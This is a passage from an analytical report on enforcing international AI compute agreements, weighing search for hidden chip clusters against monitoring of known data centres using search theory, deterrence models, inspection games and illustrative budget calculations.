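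The spokesman could at least count launches, but an enforcement body can't count the training runs that a violator abandons or slows down, so it couldn't measure disruption directly. Claims of disruption are also convenient for an agency that has found nothing. It is safer to ask what a violator would have to do to avoid the search, and what that would cost.

The IAEA believed that routine sampling in the 1980s would easily have exposed Iraq's nuclear weapons program. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that Iraq might then have built its secret facilities elsewhere. Sampling would still have helped, because separate sites would have made the program much more expensive and difficult, and perhaps easier to spot by other means.

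AI training has a similar weakness, because splitting up a large run makes it much more expensive. By contrast, a cryptocurrency miner who moves from one warehouse into twenty houses loses little income, since the machines work independently. By the estimates given earlier, a violator who wanted 10^26 FLOP and replaced a single 2 MW site with thousands of small nodes would pay almost forty times as much for hardware. A search could therefore impose that cost even if it found nothing, though the effect on smaller runs would be much weaker.

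None of this happens unless the violator believes the search is real. Dillon points out that a laboratory could deter just as well by analyzing only some of the air samples, as long as the target doesn't know which ones. An enforcement body could similarly photograph whole regions, study a random selection of the images and store the rest until a tip arrives. But if it visibly ignores small sites, violators will learn that.

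Searches can also make the remaining targets harder to find. Iran put Fordow inside a mountain, and Malaysian officials now have to look for cryptocurrency mines in private homes. A violator training a large model would be at a serious disadvantage after moving to smaller sites, but one who only runs copies of a finished model could move them into separate buildings and lose almost nothing.

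## Weighing the value of a detection against the cost of search

A search can cost a lot and find little, as the hunt for Iraqi launchers did. An enforcement body therefore needs a way to judge beforehand whether a search for hidden AI chips is worth paying for.

### A test for a search

A search is worth its cost if

P × G × H + D > S + F + I

P is the chance, estimated before the search, that a hidden project exists (the prior). G is how much the search raises the chance of catching the project in time. H is the harm that catching it averts, and D is the value of deterring other projects through the search. The terms weighed against these are S, the cost of the search, F, the cost of following up false alarms, and I, the damage from intruding on people and governments. All of these must cover the same period.

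G should include only the difference the search makes, and it is easy to overstate because informants or chip records might have exposed the project anyway. If inspectors might find the site and still fail to shut it down, H is smaller than the total harm the project could do.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a hidden project exists, a search would raise the chance of catching it in time from 30% to 50%, and catching it would avert $100 billion in harm. The search is then worth $1 billion (0.05 × 0.20 × $100 billion), before counting deterrence. The table changes one input at a time. All the numbers are invented.

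| Case | Prior | Timely detection | Harm averted | Value of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 5% | 30% to 50% | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Low prior | 1% | 30% to 50% | $100 billion | $200 million |
| High prior | 20% | 30% to 50% | $100 billion | $4 billion |
| Weak search | 5% | 30% to 35% | $100 billion | $250 million |
| Strong search | 5% | 30% to 80% | $100 billion | $2.5 billion |
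| Small harm | 5% | 30% to 50% | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Huge harm | 5% | 30% to 50% | $10 trillion | $100 billion |

Doubling any input doubles the result, so the most uncertain input matters most. That is clearly the harm, whose estimates span a factor of 10,000, compared with 20 for the prior and 10 for the gain in detection. Someone who expects a hidden project to cause a costly crime and someone who expects it to cause a global catastrophe will disagree about whether the search is worth its cost, even if they agree on everything else.

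The prior is also hard to estimate. Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total computing power, so a hidden project there might have enough hardware. But those chips are probably scattered among many buyers, and their existence doesn't show that anyone has gathered them for a secret project.

If the harm is large enough, almost any search is worth its cost. The enforcement body can then choose between methods by comparing their cost per percentage point of timely detection. In the base case, each point is worth $50 million. At the prices given earlier, one set of detailed satellite images of the continental United States would cost between $120 million and $2.4 billion. To justify that cost, the images would have to add at least 2.4 points at the low price and 48 points at the high one.

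Following up false alarms can cost more than the search. The satellite search in the earlier example wrongly flagged about 50,000 buildings. Checking them all would cost $2.75 billion at $55,000 a visit, Dillon's figure for an ordinary nuclear inspection. Checking only the 500 that power records also flagged would cost about $28 million. A warehouse visit should cost less than a nuclear inspection, but in the base case the longer list would be worth checking only if each visit cost less than $20,000.

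### What search theory adds

The gain in detection depends on how much effort goes into the search. The mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out the basic theory for the US Navy during the Second World War, when ships and aircraft were hunting submarines. Lawrence Stone's *Theory of Optimal Search* (1975) developed it further, almost entirely for targets that stay still. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) lists later applications, including the searches for the lost submarine Scorpion and the wreck of Air France flight 447.

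Koopman's theory measures effort by how much ground the searcher covers:

coverage = speed × width of the strip examined × time ÷ area to be searched

A coverage of 1 is one full sweep, which is certain to find a target that stays still if the sensor never misses and the strips don't overlap. A moving target may slip from an unsearched strip into one the searcher has just left. If it moves at random, earlier searching doesn't rule out any location, so each small, equal amount of effort has the same chance of finding it.

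Suppose the searcher divides one sweep into 100 flights, each covering 1% of the area. The chance that all of them miss is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With more and smaller flights, this approaches e^−1, where e is about 2.718. The chance of finding the target after c sweeps is therefore

1 − e^−c

One sweep has a 63% chance of finding a moving target, and three sweeps have a 95% chance. Finding a moving target with near certainty therefore costs about three times as much as finding a still one. The last column below uses the base case's $50 million per point, and assumes that only the search can find the project and that every find comes in time.

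| Full sweeps | Still target | Moving target | Gain from the latest sweep | Value of that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 63% | 63 points | $3.2 billion |
| 2 | 100% | 86% | 23 points | $1.2 billion |
| 3 | 100% | 95% | 9 points | $430 million |
| 4 | 100% | 98% | 3 points | $160 million |
| 5 | 100% | 99% | 1 point | $58 million |

If each sweep costs $100 million, the first four are worth paying for and the fifth isn't. If each costs $500 million, only the first two are. If the harm were ten times as large, six of the $100 million sweeps would be worth paying for instead of four. So although the size of the harm largely determines whether to search at all, a large error in estimating it changes the best number of sweeps relatively little.

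#### When the formula applies

Whether a target's movement matters depends on how fast the search is. If a container moves once a month and the enforcement body can search the whole region in three days, the container will usually stay put during the search. The kind of movement matters too. *A mathematical model for calculating non detection probability*, a thesis, simulated a target wandering around a fixed sensor. When the target made long journeys compared with the size of the area, its chance of escaping approached the value given by Koopman's formula. When it made only short journeys, it behaved like a slowly diffusing particle, which requires a different formula. The 63% figure therefore doesn't apply to a truck that moves only between neighboring warehouses.

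The table also overstates what a searcher would find, because no real sensor is perfect. A second sweep may find a site that clouds hid during the first, but a site that looks like a hotel from above will look like one on every sweep. If 40% of hidden sites looked completely ordinary, repeated sweeps could find at most the other 60%. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) distinguishes detecting an object from recognizing it as the one sought. Radar on ice patrol flights, for example, detects both icebergs and ships, and the crew tells them apart by measuring each object's course and speed. With AI chips, recognition is probably the harder part, since a camera can easily photograph a container without showing what is inside.

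Stone, Royset and Washburn extend the theory to moving targets, but their main results assume that the target doesn't react to the search. A violator who learns where the searchers are going could evade them better than one who moves at random.

#### Starting late

A searcher often begins with an old sighting. The longer the delay, the larger the area the target could have reached. A standard approximation for the chance of finding it by time t is

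1 − exp[−(V × W ÷ πU²) × (1/τ − 1/t)]

V is the searcher's speed, W the width of the strip, U the target's speed, and τ the delay before the search starts, with both times counted from the sighting. Washburn's *Expanding Area Search Experiments* found the formula imperfect but reasonably accurate for a target trying to escape.

Suppose an aircraft flies at 400 km/h, examines a strip 10 km wide, and is looking for a vessel that travels at 20 km/h. If the search starts an hour after the vessel is sighted and continues indefinitely, the aircraft has a 96% chance of finding it. That chance falls to 41% if the search starts after six hours, and to 12% if it starts after a day. Doubling the vessel's speed lowers the chance as much as quadrupling the delay. AI chips on a truck are somewhat easier to find, because the area they could be in stops growing once the truck parks.

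#### Where to look, and what an empty search means

Koopman also showed how to divide effort between places. The searcher should start with the likeliest place and move on only when further effort there would raise the chance of detection no more than effort elsewhere. Suppose a moving target has an 80% chance of being in one region and a 20% chance of being in another of equal size, and the budget is enough to sweep one region once. Splitting the effort equally gives a 39% chance of success, while putting it all into the likelier region gives 51%. With a larger budget, the searcher should give the likelier region about 1.4 sweeps before starting on the other.

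After a search that finds nothing, the searcher can update the probabilities and plan the next stage. According to *Search strategy in a complex and dynamic environment* (2020), which applies search theory to the missing airliner MH370, Koopman proved that planning in stages gives the same chance of success as planning with the full budget known from the start. An enforcement body can therefore fund one sweep and decide on the second later without reducing its chance of success, as long as the target's likely whereabouts haven't changed.

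An empty search is also informative. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a hidden project exists, and one sweep has a 63% chance of finding it if it does. One empty sweep lowers the chance that the project exists to 1.9%, and three empty sweeps lower it to about 0.3%. But if there is an even chance that the project is of a kind the method can't detect, the estimate never falls below about 2.6%, however often the enforcement body searches.

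Before spending much on sweeps, an enforcement agency should ask whether records or informants could narrow the search area. The Coast Guard's book recommends vigorous investigation from the first alert, and describes emergency beacons as a way to "take the search out of search and rescue". Some of these beacons transmit a serial number that rescuers can look up in a database. A chip registry with location checks would serve the same purpose, although violators, unlike shipwrecked sailors, don't want to be found.

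### Finding it in time

A detection is worth most while the project is unfinished. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay for the national security website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) writes that detecting a banned training run after the model has been trained and copied provides "information, not a warning". A model is a set of files, so seizing the chips doesn't destroy it once copies exist elsewhere.

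Even a late find may prevent some harm. If the violator needs thousands of copies running at once, closing a large site still hinders it, and governments can prepare for what the model might do. If a handful of copies is enough, closing the site may achieve almost nothing. Suppose the search in the base case still raises the chance of detection by 20 percentage points, but half of the finds come late and avert only a tenth of the harm. The value of the search then falls from $1 billion to $550 million.

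The value of a detection also depends on how quickly the enforcement body can act on it. Suppose the body makes one sweep a year for a moving target, then needs six months to confirm a find and get inside. Against a two-year project, it has 18 months in which a find is useful, and a 78% chance of making one. Against a six-month project, it has no chance of acting in time. If it could respond in one month, its chances would rise to 85% for the two-year project and 34% for the six-month one. Faster inspections may therefore be a better use of money than more sweeps against short projects.

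The relevant deadline depends on the agreement. The single cluster of about 2,000 H100-equivalents described earlier would need two years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but would pass the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about a week. No realistic search could prevent that breach, but a search might still stop the run long before the model became as capable as the violator wanted. The test should count that as a timely detection.

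Daley also wants the parties to agree in advance on a rapid challenge process and on consequences that grow with the violation, such as extra inspections followed by loss of market access. Otherwise they might spend the remaining time arguing about what to do.

### A hidden project under open development and under a halt

The harm that a detection averts depends on what other developers are doing. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, companies keep developing AI in monitored data centers. In one branch of the scenario, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them are used for AI research, so the open projects have about 200 times as much research compute as the covert one.

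The group argues that computing power is a main driver of AI progress and that a covert project would fall too far behind to matter much. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize a podcast interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo says a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open projects. *Introducing Plan A* says the hidden 1.5% of chips would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. A passage from the scenario, quoted on the AI Futures Project blog, gives a covert project a less than 10% chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win.

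The hidden project is still enormous in absolute terms. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, 500,000 H100s would match the training compute of Grok 4 in about a month and pass the MIRI draft's ceiling in an hour and a half. If governments had halted open development, a project that is a minor problem under Plan A could be the most advanced AI program in the world, and its lead could grow every year.

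Suppose, with invented figures, that catching the project averts $10 billion of harm under open development and $1 trillion under a halt. If the other inputs stay as they were in the base case, the same search is worth $100 million under open development and $10 billion under a halt.

A halt would also change the other inputs, partly in the searchers' favor. With most data centers switched off, a large unidentified power load would have fewer innocent explanations, although it could still be a hospital or a cold store. A violator would struggle to replace worn-out chips if factories had stopped making them. It might also struggle to turn an AI lead into power in a world with few robots and no large clusters to take over. The effect on the prior probability of cheating is unclear, because cheating offers a bigger prize when everyone else has stopped, but governments that agree to stop are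 probably frightened of AI themselves.

#### Objections to the relative-compute argument

Plan A requires companies to publish their research, so the hidden project would get new algorithms without doing the research itself. The group proposes slowing work on algorithms and letting most progress come from larger amounts of compute, which a hidden project can't copy. In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario that contains Plan A, one critic argued that researchers may well publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another participant thought this unlikely because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute. Sharing such an algorithm only between the American and Chinese governments might not help, since each could then run it without the other's knowledge.

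Training will need less compute over time, and this problem is more predictable. Plan A pauses in the mid-2030s at AI that matches top human experts, and spends about ten years on making it safe. The frontier stops advancing during the pause, so the hidden project has a fixed target. If the compute needed to reach a given level fell threefold a year, a 200-fold disadvantage would disappear in less than five years. If it fell 1.5-fold a year, the slower pace that Rahman assumes under an agreement, this would take about 13 years. This calculation is crude because it assumes that the project can use every improvement and lacks only compute. It also uses the smaller estimate of the project's size. Under the larger estimate, a 1.5% share of 200 million H100-equivalents, the project would have 3 million. Its disadvantage would then be only 33-fold, and would disappear in about three years at the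 faster rate or nine at the slower one.

As training gets cheaper, smaller sites become dangerous, so finding a project is worth more but is less likely. At some point searching stops being worthwhile, even though a project could do as much harm as ever. *Introducing Plan A* accepts this, saying that an agreement between countries that don't trust each other becomes impossible once a few scattered supercomputers can train a dangerous AI.

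Some harm doesn't require a lead over other projects. A group that wants help with a biological weapon needs a model above a certain level of ability, and it makes little difference to the group that better models exist elsewhere. Open development may help defenders, who would have those better models, but they still might not be able to stop a particular attack. The relative-compute argument is convincing against the fear that a hidden project will win a race, at least while the open projects keep advancing. It is a much weaker reason to think that a search for dangerous misuse isn't worth the money.

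### Deterrence

A search can also be worthwhile because of projects that never start. In the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, an offender weighs the gain from getting away with it against the chance and size of the punishment. In a simple version, a violator goes ahead if

(1 − chance of being caught) × gain > chance of being caught × penalty

If the gain and the penalty are both worth $10 billion, a 30% chance of being caught leaves cheating attractive, with an expected gain of $7 billion against an expected penalty of $3 billion. At 50% the two sides are equal, so the base-case search would bring this violator to the point of giving up. If the penalty were only $2 billion, the chance of being caught would have to reach 83% for the two sides to be equal.

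Suppose the search deters one project in five, so the prior falls from 5% to 4%. At the new detection rate of 50%, each percentage point taken off the prior saves $500 million, so the total value of the search rises from $1 billion to $1.5 billion. The calculation applies the new detection rate only to the projects that remain a threat, so that no project is counted as both deterred and caught.

In Becker's model, it makes sense to raise penalties, because a heavy fine costs society less than a large police force. This is harder with states. According to Rodriguez and Cox, if the deal under Plan A broke down, the parties would destroy the data centers built since it began. This penalty is severe, but it also falls on the countries that complied, so they might hesitate to impose it. Smaller penalties like Daley's are more believable but deter less. And if a government thinks secret AI could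 bring lasting dominance, the gain may be too large for any plausible penalty to outweigh.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China could benefit from signing Plan A and cheating even if its covert project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States down. A covert project's low chance of winning is therefore not enough to show that nobody would try one.

A search can also deter cheating by making it more expensive, as in the earlier example of a violator who replaces one cluster with thousands of small nodes. Teague and colleagues call another example, an underwater data center, "strategically uneconomic", since it makes sense only for an operator that cares more about concealment than about cost or performance.

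### Privacy and state secrets

Intrusion is the hardest harm to value in dollars, and it falls mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. A satellite image of a warehouse roof reveals little. A year of someone's electricity use reveals more, and an inspection can expose trade secrets. Suppose inspectors visit 500 innocent sites, and one visit in a hundred leads to a leak of secrets worth $100 million. The expected loss is $500 million, half the value of the search in the base case. That figure leaves out harms with no market price, such as living under constant monitoring. Another commenter on the same blog found real-time monitoring of all computing by the American and Chinese governments at least as frightening as superintelligent AI.

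Between states, the main concern is spying. Daley recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections would have given reassurance, but they would also have made spying easier. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

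Daley expects the same conflict over AI, because one cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the military. An inspector checking the size of a training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work. Better analysis increases this risk, because software that can detect a banned run from power and network data can also reveal a laboratory's schedule. A state also has to consider what a rival might extract from stored records years later.

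A state that fears spying may restrict access. Its rival is then less certain about compliance and demands more access, and domestic opponents of the agreement use the uncertainty to raise their own demands. More access renews the first state's fear of spying. Daley concludes that a technically better monitoring system can leave less room for an agreement.

In the test, the intrusion cost includes the risk of having no agreement. Suppose an agreement would avert $100 billion in harm, and demanding a particular inspection right makes the states 2 percentage points less likely to sign. The demand then has an expected cost of $2 billion, twice what the search in the base case is worth. Demanding the right could also make an agreement more likely, if a government refuses to sign without strong inspection rights.

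Daley proposes designing monitoring to reveal whether a state complies and as little else as possible, and letting the inspected state check what the monitors collected and kept. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether this can work against a rival government. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, which are much narrower than monitoring a whole treaty.

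Friedman makes a similar criticism of Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The parties would have to trust each other not to use inspections for espionage. By the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspections and on preventing data leaks hasn't started or isn't on track. The scenario allows about three years to go from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement. Money is a smaller obstacle. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, adding perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

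Daley's argument applies most strongly to monitoring inside known sites, where the secrets are. Much of a search for hidden sites takes place outside the building. Satellites need no access, so a state can't reduce what they reveal by refusing to sign. The conflict arises when a lead points to a secret military site that may have nothing to do with AI. Inspectors could first check only the site's power supply and cooling, and ask to see the chips only if those measurements didn't rule out a large cluster.

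## Dividing the budget between search and known sites

A violator could hide its chips, or it could run a banned training job inside a registered data center and hope that the monitors miss it. If an enforcement body spends its whole budget on search, the second option becomes easier, but spending everything on monitors leaves no money to look for hidden sites. The best split depends largely on whether the violator can see it and react.

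### Two routes and one budget

Suppose the enforcement body has $500 million, and the violator can cheat either at a known site or at a hidden one. Spending e on one of these routes detects a violation there with probability

1 − exp(−e/c)

This is the earlier formula for finding a moving target, with spending in place of sweeps (exp means 2.718 raised to the power in parentheses). The number c measures how difficult detection is. Spending c has the same effect as one sweep, and each extra dollar adds less to the chance of detection than the one before.

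Let c be $50 million for known sites, where inspectors have the address and can count the chips, and $450 million for hidden sites. Assume that a hidden project is worth 30% as much to the violator as one at a known site, because it would probably have fewer chips and use them less efficiently. Assume also that a violator who gets caught gains nothing, and that the harm to everyone else is proportional to the violator's gain. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured c for either kind of site.

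If the body spends x million dollars on known sites and the rest on search, the violator can expect to gain

known site: exp(−x/50)

hidden site: 0.3 × exp(−(500 − x)/450)

where 1 is the worth of an undetected project at a known site.

#### When the violator doesn't react

Some violators choose a route for reasons that have nothing to do with enforcement. A company that already runs a large data center may simply use it. Suppose the two routes are equally likely. The body then wants the average of the two gains to be as small as possible, so it should put each million where it reduces that average most. Leaving out the factor of one half that applies to both, the next million reduces the gain by

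known site: (1/50) × exp(−x/50)

hidden site: (0.3/450) × exp(−(500 − x)/450)

The first million is worth 0.02 at known sites and about 0.00067 in search, so known sites should get everything until the value of the next million there has fallen 30-fold. This happens at 50 × ln 30, or $170 million, where ln is the natural logarithm. After that, the body should keep the two values equal by spending nine dollars on search for every dollar at known sites, because c is nine times as large for search. The remaining $330 million splits into $33 million for known sites and $297 million for search, which brings the total for known sites to about $203 million.

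#### When the violator picks the better route

A violator who knows how the body divides its money will choose the route that offers more, so the body has to choose the division that makes the violator's better route least attractive.

With no enforcement at all, a project at a known site is worth 1 and a hidden one 0.3, so the violator chooses the known site. Money for search would achieve nothing at this stage, because it would protect against a route that the violator doesn't want. The body first has to bring the gain at known sites down to 0.3:

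exp(−x/50) = 0.3, so x = 50 × ln(1/0.3) ≈ 60

The first $60 million should therefore all go to known sites. After that, the two routes are equally attractive to a violator, and the body has to make both less attractive together, which again takes nine dollars of search for each dollar at known sites. The remaining $440 million splits into $44 million for known sites and $396 million for search, which brings the total for known sites to about $104 million. Moving money in either direction would make one route more attractive, and the violator would take it.

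The table compares the two splits with a third one that divides the money in proportion to what each project is worth.

| Known sites / search ($ million) | Detection at known sites | Detection at hidden sites | Violator's average gain, no reaction | Violator's gain if it reacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 203 / 297 | 98% | 48% | 8.6% | 15.5% |
| 104 / 396 | 88% | 59% | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| 385 / 115 | over 99% | 23% | 11.6% | 23.2% |

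Proportional division does worse than the first split in both columns, although it looks fair. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) found something similar when it compared defending sites against chance events with defending them against terrorists. Money should go to the sites where it has the most effect if the threat is chance, and to reducing the damage at the most vulnerable sites if an opponent chooses the target. Neither policy matched the common practice of dividing money proportionally.

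A violator who reacts gains a quarter more under the first split than under the second, while one who doesn't react gains 44% more under the second. If the body thinks there is an even chance that the violator reacts, it should spend about $154 million on known sites and $346 million on search. A rival state can probably learn roughly how an agency divides its budget, so the second split seems the safer starting point for a treaty. A national agency that mostly worries about careless companies could stay closer to the first.

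### Inspection games

The second calculation comes from a branch of game theory. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes an inspection game as a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether someone keeps to a legal obligation that they may want to break. The inspector looks for the scheme that works best against a violator who plans, ideally one that makes cheating pointless. According to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), Dresher in 1962 and Kuhn in 1963 introduced these games because the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to monitor their arms control agreements.

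*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes Dresher's game, in which an inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. The violator can count the visits and cheats at most once. Suppose there are two months and one inspection, and the violator gains 1 by cheating undetected, loses 1 if caught and gets 0 by obeying. If the inspector always came in the same month, the violator could cheat safely in the other. The inspector's best plan is to inspect in the first month with a probability of one third. Cheating in the first month then brings the violator an expected gain of 2/3 − 1/3, or 1/3. Waiting also brings 1/3, because there is a one-in-three chance that the inspector has used up the visit and the violator can cheat safely in the second month. Otherwise the violator obeys and gets 0.

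This matters for an AI agreement that gives each side a fixed number of visits a year. If the inspectors use them all by the end of September, everyone knows there will be no visits in the last three months. The inspectors should hold some back or keep the number secret.

Early versions assumed that an inspection at the right moment always exposes the violation. From the 1980s, work on the nuclear nonproliferation treaty added false alarms and missed violations, according to *Multi-agent interaction and nonlinear Markov games* (2019). *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* (Avenhaus and Kilgour, 2004) contains the model most similar to the budget model. Its inspector divides a fixed amount of effort between two independent parties and may miss a violation by either. The budget model replaces the two parties with two routes open to one violator. In later work described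 in *Multi-agent interaction and nonlinear Markov games*, the inspector divides the effort among several countries and then among the facilities in each.

#### When to concentrate the money

Avenhaus and Kilgour show that how an inspector should divide effort depends on the shape of the detection curve. If each extra dollar raises the chance of detection by less than the one before, as with 1 − exp(−e/c), the inspector should spread the effort across the parties by a fixed rule. If each extra dollar raises it by more, the inspector should pick one party at random and spend everything on it.

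A search could have the second shape if it needs expensive equipment before it finds anything. Suppose a thorough survey of a region costs $400 million and finds 80% of the hidden sites there, while spending half that amount finds nothing. If the budget is $400 million and hidden sites are equally likely to be in either of two regions, splitting the money evenly finds no sites. Tossing a coin to choose which region to survey creates a 40% chance of finding a hidden site in either one, as long as the violator can't learn the result in time to move.

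Avenhaus and Kilgour also warn that fixing the division of effort in advance can waste much of it. If a treaty required the body in the example to spend 80% of its money on known sites, a violator who reacted to that split could expect to gain 24% of the value of an undetected project at a known site, twice as much as under the best split.

#### How much it takes to deter everyone

Avenhaus and Kilgour also ask what level of resources is enough to deter all violations. The budget model can answer this once it includes a penalty. Under the deterrence rule described earlier, keeping a violator honest on a given route requires spending

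e = c × ln(1 + gain/penalty)

If the penalty equals the value of a project at a known site, the body needs $35 million for known sites and $118 million for search, a total of $153 million. If the penalty is only a fifth as large, the body needs $90 million for known sites and $412 million for search, a total of $502 million, which is slightly more than its whole budget. A credible penalty can therefore replace a lot of searching.

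#### What both calculations leave out

Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish inspection games from search problems such as a submarine evading a destroyer, in which the evader is doing nothing illegal and the searcher has no rule to enforce. Looking for hidden chips combines the two, because a potential violator decides whether to break the rule and, if they do, tries to evade a search. The budget model represents that entire search with a single number, c.

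It also treats a late detection like an early one. Avenhaus and Krieger quote the aim of nuclear inspections as deterring violations "by the risk of early detection", and much of their book is about how long a violation lasts before an inspector finds it. A body that needs six months to enter a hidden site but one day to enter a known one should give less weight to detections at hidden sites. This could favor spending more on known sites, or using some of the search money to speed up entry.

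The model also omits false alarms, even though they are probably much more common in search than at a site with a complete list of chips. It assumes that harm rises and falls with the violator's gain, but a small group that wants an AI model for one attack may gain little money or power and still do great harm.

The 30% is the least objective input. *Verifying the absence of undeclared activities* (Canty and Avenhaus, 1996) studies how to divide resources once inspectors may also look for undeclared activities, and its best inspection probabilities depend on a subjective assessment of how important each location is. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2011) aims to provide a formal, quantified basis for dividing effort among countries, in keeping with the objectivity that the nuclear treaty originally stressed.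 An AI agreement would probably need both a formal method and subjective judgment, because governments can agree on a formula but will still argue about how dangerous a hidden site is.

### Changing the inputs

The next table changes one input at a time and works out both splits again.

| Case | Search budget, no reaction ($ million) | Search budget, violator reacts ($ million) | Average gain, no reaction | Gain if violator reacts |
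|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 297 | 396 | 8.6% | 12.4% |
| Search twice as hard | 280 | 417 | 11.6% | 18.9% |
| Search half as hard | 298 | 360 | 4.9% | 6.1% |
| Known sites half as hard | 377 | 445 | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Hidden project worth 15% | 266 | 365 | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| Hidden project worth 100% | 351 | 450 | 25% | 37% |
| Total budget of $100 million | 0 | 36 | 22% | 28% |

In the second row, where search is twice as hard, the first calculation moves $17 million out of search and the second moves $21 million into it. If violations occur by chance, the enforcement body should spend less where its money achieves less. But a violator who reacts will go wherever detection is weakest, so the body has to move money into search to follow. Even then, the violator's gain rises by half.

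The last row shows how a small agency should divide its budget. If violators don't react, it should search for hidden sites only after spending $170 million on known ones. If they do react, it should start searching after spending $60 million on known ones.

### Who says what about priorities

#### Search fails first, but research may gain more elsewhere

Koopmanschap and Barten expect search to fail first as thresholds drop. But they don't conclude that research should concentrate on search, because progress there may be harder than in monitoring known sites or controlling new chips.

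The table only partly supports this view. If research halved the difficulty of search, the gain of a violator who reacts would fall from 12.4% to 6.1%. Halving the difficulty of monitoring known sites would cut it only to 11.2%. Research on known sites would therefore be the better choice only if the same money produced about five times as many halvings. If the violator doesn't react, it would need only about twice as many.

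Controlling new chips does much better. If it halved a hidden project's value by keeping the project small, the gain would fall to 6.7%, almost as large a drop as from halving the difficulty of search. The chip supply chain has few firms to monitor, so controlling new chips may well be easier than improving search. The paper's advice therefore looks sound if "elsewhere" means the supply chain, but weak if it means better monitoring of data centers.

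A falling threshold also makes known sites more expensive to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that more actors become able to break the agreement, even though the technical task at each chip stays the same. Doubling both values of c would have the same effect as halving the budget.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that controlling new chips makes later searches unnecessary. In the model, this is true if compute at known sites grows 2.6-fold in a year, the hidden project can't grow, and its worth depends on its size relative to the others. After a year, the hidden project is worth 11.5% instead of 30%. That is less than the 12.4% a violator could already expect at a known site, so the body could stop searching without making cheating more attractive.

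This argument fails under a halt, because the hidden project doesn't become relatively smaller, and it fails if the danger is misuse rather than losing a race. Smuggling also shows how hard it is to control every new chip. The argument is a good reason to search hard at the start and less later, but not to stop searching after the first year.

#### Independent layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, and two use devices attached to the chips to record network traffic or measurements such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. In principle, each layer could verify compliance by itself if governments implemented it fully. Satellite images and open sources are less robust, so they only supplement these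 layers.

There is no reason to have several layers under the budget model, taken literally. If two methods work independently on the same route, their chances of missing a violation multiply, so the exponents e/c add. The body would then do best by spending all its money on the method with the lowest c.

Layering search methods becomes worthwhile when each method has a blind spot that money can't remove. Suppose a satellite search can never recognize 40% of hidden sites. A violator who knows this can always expect a gain of at least 12% (0.4 × 0.3), however much the body spends on satellites. A second method with an independent 40% blind spot would lower this minimum to 4.8% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.3). If both methods have the same blind spot, the minimum stays at 12%, so the body should look for methods that fail for different reasons. Informants and satellites probably do, since a loyal workforce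 can keep a site secret from informants but doesn't shrink the cooling plant that satellites can detect.

The three layers that rely on people cover both routes, because each can serve every verification goal in the paper, including the search for hidden data centers. Suppose a $50 million informant program has a 20% chance of exposing a violation on either route, and the body takes the money from the rest of its budget. The gain of a violator who reacts then falls from 12.4% to about 11.0%. A 10% chance of exposure would be enough to offset the cut to the rest of the budget. The layers that rely on people are also the closest to ready, because a reporting program needs no new technology, while the technical layers still need a lot of research.

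The paper covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for months at a time. Its optimistic conclusions don't apply to a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, where c for hidden sites could be far higher.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately makes the more pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train across many data centers with minimal losses, so rules have to cover small sites as well. If this made a hidden project worth as much as one at a known site, search would get $450 million in the second calculation, and the gain would still be 37%. Rahman's simulation suggests heavy losses for large runs over tiny nodes, so the assumption seems too pessimistic for those runs, but it may be about right for hidden sites of a few thousand chips with good connections.

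They also think satellites, intelligence and other tools that don't need the other side's cooperation can show roughly what a state is doing but are of limited use for checking what its chips compute. These tools therefore can't replace access to known sites, however good they become.

#### Registries, informants and inspections

Rahman's "very low" rating for monitoring internet traffic corresponds to a very high c in the model, so this monitoring would get no money under either calculation while cheaper methods are available.

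The registries, whistleblower programs and challenge inspections that he recommends don't fit the model so neatly, because they depend on one another. A registry or an informant produces a lead, and an inspection turns it into a confirmed violation. The chances multiply:

chance of detection = chance of a lead × chance of confirming it

If the body gets a lead on 60% of hidden projects and confirms half of its leads, it detects 30% of them. Getting leads on another 10% of projects would raise detection to 35%, while confirming another 10% of leads would raise it to 36%. The body should usually improve whichever rate is lower, and a budget that buys excellent satellites but only four inspectors probably neglects confirmation.

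Rahman also notes that registries and limits on unregistered hardware make whistleblowers more useful, because a violator who has to run more nodes needs more people. Paying for one measure can therefore lower c for another. The simple model leaves out this effect, so a budget based on it would underfund the registry.

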